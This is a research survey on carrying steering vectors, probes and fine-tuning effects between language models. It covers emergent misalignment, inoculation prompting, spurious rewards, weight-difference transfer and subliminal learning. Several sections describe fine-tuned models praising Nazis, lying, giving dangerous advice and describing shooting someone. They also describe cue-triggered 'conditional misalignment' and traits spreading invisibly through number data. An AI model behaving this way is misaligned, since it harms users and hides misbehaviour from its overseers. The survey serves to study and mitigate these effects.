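The first successes came in 2025, mostly between models in the same family. Bello's team transferred a vector for "dogs" from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion. The vector changed the larger model's completion of a sentence from a remark about a new religion to one about a dog-catcher and fleas. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues transferred vectors that make a model refuse harmful requests or ignore a hidden trigger planted in its training (*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors transferred by a rotation scored within 5.6 points of the target model's own vectors on a measure of steering.

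*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports only partial success. The team used general web text to fit maps between the activations of two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The Gemma map lost a good deal of information, as the larger model's loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28 when it was given translated activations from the smaller one. The team then transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. These worked about as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

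Results across model families were harder to interpret. Agarwal (2026) reported that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models with more than about 1.7 billion weights, but less well in smaller ones. Pinto notes that Agarwal measured success as a win rate at a chosen steering strength, and the result might differ at another strength.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found a reason to distrust apparent successes. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families, each with 1 to 3 billion weights, on examples of insecure code. The models then began adding unrequested code to their answers. For each model, Syed built a vector from the average change in its activations and subtracted it while the model ran. This reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models,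 random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Syed then mapped each vector into the other three models. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of affected answers, by between 13 and 46. But in all six, a random vector of the same length produced at least half the reduction. These six transfers were into the three models where random vectors had previously had almost no effect, so the mapped vectors, and the random ones matched to them, were probably longer than the models' own. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model enough to suppress a behaviour, so researchers who measure only how much the behaviour falls can mistake disruption for transfer.

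In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tried to correct small models using activations mapped from larger ones. They found that a map fitted on one subject failed on others, where its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

### Eleven models and 110 pairs

In November 2026, the same three researchers and two others published a much larger test, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. That makes 110 pairs, counting transfer from model A to model B separately from transfer from B to A. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and repeated the main experiments with five random seeds.

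They carried three kinds of direction:

- **Refusal:** the average difference between activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests.
- **Correctness:** the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers to 50 questions. The researchers used it to choose among possible answers, by picking the one whose activations lay furthest along the direction.
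- **Sentiment:** the average difference between activations on 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews, used to classify new reviews.

Only the refusal direction steers the model. The other two read its activations without changing what it does.

The team varied the texts used to fit the maps. They fitted the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions in nine domains, then added prompts of the kind each direction deals with: harmful and harmless instructions, questions with possible answers attached, or reviews. The fitting used no labels for these prompts, and none of them appeared in the test or in the set that defined the direction.

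The refusal and correctness results measure recovery, which is the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. For correctness, zero is set at the score the model gets by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so a bad direction can score below zero.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
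|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the direction's own datasets | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

ARC is the science exam, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The targets' own sentiment directions averaged 89.5%.

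Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, whether the researchers created them in the target model or transferred them from the source model. Syed's mapped vectors failed this control. Inducing refusal is also a stricter test, because a random direction may well stop a model from adding code but is unlikely to make it refuse a harmless request.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B had to name three jobs related to computer programming. When steered with a refusal vector transferred from Qwen2.5-7B by the general map, it listed the jobs as usual. With the better map, it replied "I can't help with that information", the same reply it gave with its own vector.

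The map needed few extra prompts for refusal. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones gave an average recovery of 102%, although the worst of 500 runs reached only 44%. Correctness on ARC improved more slowly, from 16% to 43% with ten extra questions and to 88% with 200.

With the extra prompts, refusal directions transferred equally well within and between families, and differences in size hardly mattered. The smallest model's vector recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Transfers to the two targets with fewer than 1.7 billion weights, the range where Agarwal saw weaker results, recovered 97% and 102%. Size did matter for correctness on ARC, where directions from the two smallest models sometimes made the target perform worse than it did with no direction.

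The refusal averages cover 100 pairs because the team excluded Mistral-7B as a target. That model rarely refused even harmful requests, and its own vector had little effect. For each target, the team measured recovery at a single strength, the lowest of five at which the target's own vector made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 67% with the general map and 95% with the extra prompts, though these figures come from one seed.

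### When is carrying a direction worthwhile?

Transferring a refusal vector from another model saves no work, because someone with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can build one directly in the target model. In one comparison, a vector built this way recovered 97% of the full effect, and the transferred vector recovered 103%. The transfer still shows that the two models represent something about refusal in corresponding ways.

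Correctness and sentiment are different, because the target's activations alone don't show which answers are right or which reviews are positive. Armstrong and colleagues looked for these directions without labels by taking the direction along which the target's activations varied most. On ARC this did worse than using no direction, and on sentiment it was 22 percentage points less accurate than a direction built from labels in the target. Directions carried over from another model did much better. On ARC, the carried direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. A developer with 50 labelled questions would do better to build the direction in the target.

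### The coverage score

Armstrong's team explain the differences between maps by how well the fitting texts cover the direction. Suppose the two models do correspond linearly, so that a source activation x becomes xA in the target, plus an offset and some random noise. Putting this into the formula for W shows that the fitted map is, on average,

$$W = SA, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \gamma I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

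The right vector for the target is vA, but the carried vector is vSA, so on average the whole error comes from S. Along an axis on which the fitting activations vary by a total amount s, S multiplies the vector by s/(s + γ). That is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and exactly 0 where they never vary. The coverage score is the share of the vector's length that remains:

$$c = \frac{\lVert vS \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

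Suppose the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activations used for fitting vary only along the first axis. If the penalty γ is close to zero, S keeps the 3 and removes the 4. This leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so the coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. In the earlier example, the right vector for the target was (4, 6, 4), but this map would produce (0, 6, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.73. Adding texts whose activations vary along the second axis would bring the coverage close to 1.

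The damage also depends on how the target represents the missing part. If the second axis corresponded to (5, 0, 5) in the target instead of (1, 0, 1), the cosine similarity would fall to 0.21. If it corresponded to (0.1, 0, 0.1), the similarity would be above 0.99. Coverage is 0.6 in all three cases. The researchers prove a general limit on the angle θ between the right vector and the average carried one:

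$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on the direction and the pair of models. For refusal, the average coverage score was 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with the full set of extra prompts. If κ is 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an error of up to 28 degrees, and 0.995 allows up to about 6.

Across more than 16,000 runs, those with higher coverage tended to have higher recovery, with rank correlations of about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, the relationship was close to a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

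However, no single cut-off works for every direction. On TruthfulQA, the general map recovered 77% of the benefit with an average coverage of only 0.64. Coverage also does not predict which pair of models will work best with a given map. For refusal with the general map, the correlation between coverage and recovery across pairs was −0.05, as expected if κ varies between pairs.

A developer without suitable prompts can instead choose a source model by inserting its mapped activations into the target on ordinary texts and measuring how much the target's next-token predictions change. Armstrong's team raised refusal recovery from 54% to 67% by picking the source that changed these predictions least. Picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

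### Which earlier failures does coverage explain?

*Thinking in Different Spaces* gives the clearest example of maps between models failing across domains. With the 11 newer models, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine had an R² of 0.47, almost as good as the single-domain maps did on their own domains. So the models corresponded within each domain, but a map fitted on one domain could not be extended to another. Even fitting a map on eight domains was not enough to make it work on the ninth, where its R² was −0.62.

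A map can work poorly on a task even when the texts used to fit it include questions from that task. The general map's texts included 600 ARC questions, but the map recovered only 16% of the benefit on ARC. The correctness direction uses activations at the end of a question followed by a possible answer, and the fitting texts contained only questions.

Coverage may also explain why Chen and Merullo's team had more success with common languages, which probably make up more of the web text they used to fit their maps. They did not test this. It is less clear whether coverage explains Syed's result, because nobody has calculated the score for those maps. Syed fitted them on 115 prompts, far fewer than the 5,400 used for the general map, but they were the same prompts that defined the vectors. Syed also used each model's last layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found a weaker linear correspondence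 (an R² of 0.34, compared with 0.47 halfway through the network).

A map can cover a direction even if it was built without examples of the behaviour. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* that safety vectors from language models still worked in image and video generators when the map was built from benign data alone. However, high coverage does not guarantee that a direction will work in the other model, because the proof assumes that the models correspond linearly. Armstrong's team found some support for this assumption, as nonlinear maps raised R² by only about 0.05.

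### Reading a concept and steering it

Two of Armstrong's three directions were used only to read a model's activations, so their success doesn't show that steering vectors would transfer between models equally well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering directly in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

Suppose the average activations for true and false statements differ by (3, 1). Within each group, the first number varies widely across statements (a variance of 9), while the second hardly varies (0.1). The second number therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones better, and a good detector relies almost entirely on it. But most of the difference between the averages is in the first number, so steering only the second would leave most of it out.

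Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_t \propto (\Sigma + tI)^{-1} d$$

Here d is the difference between the two averages and Σ describes the variation within each group. A small t favours the axes with little variation, and a very large t gives d, the usual steering vector. In the example, the direction at t = 0 is proportional to (3/9, 1/0.1), or about (0.33, 10).

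For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, detection worked best when t was near the average variance within the groups, and steering worked best when t was at least ten times larger. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of d. For sentiment, it steered about as well as d, but this seems largely because the researchers used different texts for detection and steering. The result fits AxBench's finding that a probe could detect concepts well but steer poorly.

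Steering vectors and detectors also need different methods of transfer between models. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the map from the source model to the target can convert it. Using a detector, which is a rule for scoring activations, requires translating the target's activations back into the source model's coordinates and scoring them there.

With maps fitted on neutral text, detectors carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own detector. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is only a tendency, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The target models' own detectors were also close to perfect, which makes the carried detectors look better in percentage terms. On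 a scale that corrects for this, detectors did better in nine comparisons instead of 11.

Part of the gap may come from the maps' coverage, since they fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text. The pattern was similar for a direction that makes models say they do not know. Detectors carried between models kept 89% to 96% of their advantage, while carried steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the target model's own vector produced. The steering results were measured on questions where the target's wrong answers had been inconsistent.

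### Do all models converge on the same representation?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a broader theory that would explain why maps between models work. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, text and images correspond to the shadows, and both come from the same underlying reality.

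Murphy and Brostow found evidence for the hypothesis in November 2026. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how these directions are arranged relative to one another in different models, on a scale where identical arrangements score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the average score in late layers was 0.78, of which the models' output vocabularies alone accounted for 0.64.

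They also fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for other words between language models. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. They used another rotation to transfer the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model to a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added this difference to the second model, it described a photo of a dog as an elephant. These results concern single words, and a behaviour such as refusal may not transfer as well.

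In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models can score higher on the usual similarity measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider activations raise the similarity expected by chance. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. After correcting for both effects, Gröger's team found that most of the apparent global convergence disappeared.

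Different models still placed the same items close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models can agree about which items are neighbours without agreeing about distances. If one model places three items at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 3, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the distances differ. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that only neighbourhoods converge, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

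The correction may go too far. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for the best match over many layers can remove the trend in global similarity, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) raises two other problems: researchers do not agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to, and similarity rises with performance only when measured by overlap between neighbours.

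*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that two sets of activations may be statistically similar without representing the same thing, and suggests testing representations by what a model does with them. Moving a steering vector from one model to another is one such test, and the results only partly support the convergence hypothesis. Across 17 models, Armstrong's team measured an average similarity score of 0.84 halfway through the network, but in their transfer tests, maps fitted on school maths carried over only 2% of the refusal effect. They conclude that convergence is better described as agreement within the regions a map has covered.

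## Do behaviours and recipes installed by training carry over to new situations and other models?

Developers shape most of a model's behaviour by training it, and only occasionally add vectors to its activations. The trained weights apply to every conversation, including kinds the training examples never covered. Developers may also want to use the same training recipe on another model, or copy the weight changes to it.

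### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not warn about them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models fine-tuned this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear in larger models.

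*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control datasets that Betley's team used. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either, so the apparent intent behind the flaws seems to matter more than the flaws themselves.

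The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked those eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, with two seeds, and then had it complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. Another language model rated each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored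 than the secure-code version:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others (4 to 120 billion) | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

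GPT-4o again became misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on the same sentences. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found lower alignment in all four models trained on insecure code, including the newer Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights.

Only open models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect with both seeds, but Betley's team had found a strong effect in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion. The training data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a Qwen model with only 8 billion weights reached 18% after training on risky financial advice.

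These rates are a crude measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate on Betley's eight questions can misbehave in quite different ways.

### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

The leading explanation is that the model switches from acting as a helpful assistant to acting as another character it learned to imitate in pretraining. Someone who hands over flawed code without a warning is careless or hostile, so training on such answers may make the model more likely to act like a hostile character in general.

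In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found evidence for this using a sparse autoencoder. They looked for the feature that did most to misalign the original model when they added it to the activations. In pretraining text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new character to play. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the OpenAI team could also use such features to realign misaligned models.

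Another possibility is that fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), which fits this idea, but those models also had more to lose. Two base models, which had little safety training to erode, became misaligned with one seed out of two, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole cause.

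The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other topics. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during each run and looked for the last one at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than the model trained on secure code. They recommend stopping training at that checkpoint. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding habit by then. But a non-significant difference does not prove that a model is safe, and under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

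### Inoculation prompting

A developer may want a model to learn one thing from a dataset without learning another. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals even in ordinary chats. The team next trained a model with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish without capitals.

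The training loss suggests why this works. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish token of an answer a probability of 1%. The loss on that token is then 4.6. With the instruction in the prompt, the probability might already be 95%, and the loss only 0.05. Training raises the token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. The model then has little to learn about using Spanish, but it still has to learn to use capitals.

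Tan's team tested whether the instruction has to bring out the trait. They taught a Qwen model that two characters, Alice and Bob, write in capitals and in Spanish respectively. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. In a second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it suppresses the trait afterwards.

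The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets, and misalignment fell sharply on all three. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it fell from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models still learned to write insecure code, but without most of the broader misalignment.

One of the three datasets contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it still caused some misalignment. Tan's team suggest that the model treats even these answers as a sign of malice. The success of a prompt about malice supports this only indirectly.

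An inoculation prompt works only if it brings out the trait, and safety training can prevent that. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to make models give bad advice, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

An inoculated model may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In their experiments, the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan's team had already noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could make it broadly misaligned.

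Conditional misalignment was less common, but still occurred, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. Dubiński's team note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. That training probably has both features, so the risk there may be lower than in most of these experiments.

Two other common remedies have the same weakness. One is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński's team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats and asked Betley's eight questions, first normally and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

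| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. The team also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored" when the setting was a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was a fishing trip.

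The other remedy is further training on good examples. Models that had learned to write insecure code looked aligned on standard tests after this training, but code-related cues still made them misbehave after training on 10,000 helpful chats.

These results make some earlier findings less reassuring. Betley's educational dataset had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers when questions included cues from the training prompts. In *Activation Oracles*, five of six models showed almost no emergent misalignment when ordinary chats made up half their training data. Some of those five may also have been misaligned when questions included cues from their training.

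### Random rewards that improve maths scores

A recipe that works on one model may fail on another because the models had different habits to begin with. The best-known example comes from RLVR, in which a program normally rewards correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several worse signals and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training:

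| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards mostly had no effect or lowered the score. Only rewards based on correct answers clearly improved the two OLMo models.

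Shao's team traced much of the gain to a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with any of the spurious rewards, including the coin toss, raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

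Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Using code does not explain all the gains from these rewards, however. When Shao's team rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding the right format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the same gain on MATH-500.

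### How can a coin toss teach anything?

Random rewards favour no answer on average, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the effects that remain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.10 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one at 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO favoured the choice that was more likely at the start and a simpler algorithm did not.

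Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and the model often improved more without it. They calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison does not rule out an effect from clipping, because even a small bias can build up over many updates, while the rest of the signal is mostly noise that averages out.

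Chen's team think instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If a model gets n of G attempts right, their measure of the expected damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the formula gives 4 when half are right and 0.94 when either 15 or only one is right, so it alone cannot explain why strong models benefit and weak ones do not. Better evidence comes from a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random rewards, then collapsed. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen.

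### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Qwen may have seen the MATH-500 test problems during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model could do this for any.

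Wu's team then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it cannot have memorised. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, while random rewards brought small, unstable gains at best. Shao's own results are similar. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers.

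The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most understated how well the models did before training. Other evaluations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B put its MATH-500 score at about 64% instead of 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21 points to about 7. A better test procedure might also raise the trained model's score, so the true gain is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the prompt uses the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

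Neither memorised questions nor a low baseline fully explains the newest results. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, one of the models that had not responded to random rewards, on newly generated arithmetic problems:

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
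| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | large | 26.8 points |

The last gain, an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, was unstable. Four runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, but the other four improved little. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

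Mao's team also trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the one from the end of pretraining, whichever checkpoint had written the answers. So the effect depends on what the model has already learned, not only on how many of the rewarded answers are right. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but none did without it. The training may therefore have made the model better at getting into a problem-solving routine it already had.

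The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as an open question. Shao and colleagues now say such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### What one family of models can show

Researchers often test new training methods only on Qwen models. Shao's team tried two such methods on other model families. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen but often did nothing for Llama or OLMo.

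A 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence for a new reward, since random rewards can produce a similar gain. A convincing test would include a run with random rewards, a starting score measured with a suitable prompt, problems newer than the model, and at least one other model family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests also using pass@k to measure how well each model can do the task before training, because surprising results may depend on the model already being good at it.

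### Copying the weight change to another version

When a developer releases a new base model, its fine-tuning normally has to start again. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried copying the old fine-tuning instead:

$$\Delta = m'_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{old}}, \qquad m'_{\text{new}} \approx m_{\text{new}} + \Delta$$

Researchers can transfer the effects of fine-tuning by adding m′ − m to a new model's weights, where m is the old base model's weights and m′ is its weights after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 in the old model, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new one, the result is 0.51. Every weight needs a counterpart, so the two models must have the same architecture. Researchers add the change directly, without fitting a map between the models as they sometimes do to transfer a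 steering vector.

Lin's team took the difference between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.0 with 8 billion weights and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1:

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the difference from 3.0 | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
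| Harder maths (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

Adding the weight difference between Llama 3.0 Instruct and its base model to the Llama 3.1 base model produced a model that follows instructions. On every test except IFEval, the new model scored about the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct. On MATH, it gained 34% as much as Llama 3.1 did from its own post-training. A developer who copies old fine-tuning avoids repeating it but does not get the benefit of a newer recipe.

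Copying weight changes from one model to another can also improve performance in specific languages. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised the latter's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same method did not help with Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

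To find out when copying fails, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same maths data and swapped the differences between them. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

| Difference from | Added to | Before | After | Fine-tuning directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of mid-training | End of mid-training | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
| End of pretraining | End of mid-training | 65.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
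| Early pretraining | End of mid-training | 65.5 | 19.6 | 75.5 |
| Middle of pretraining | End of pretraining | 24.4 | 39.8 | 60.4 |
| End of mid-training | End of pretraining | 24.4 | 24.0 | 60.4 |

Copying worked best between neighbouring checkpoints and when the receiving model was already good at maths. Between distant checkpoints, it could seriously damage the receiving model. Lin's team think the two models need to be linearly connected, meaning that any model with weights on the straight line between them would also work well. Even a model harmed by copying can be a useful starting point for more training. The model that fell to 19.6% reached 78.6% after further fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% from fine-tuning alone.

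### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training can also transfer a trait that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats.

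Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Another group reproduced it in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment can spread in the same way.

The trait passes mainly when teacher and student share a base model. A likely reason is that the instruction about cats slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for each number, in a way that depends on its weights. A student with the same weights can match those probabilities by moving towards the same trait. In a model with different weights, the same numbers have no particular connection with cats.

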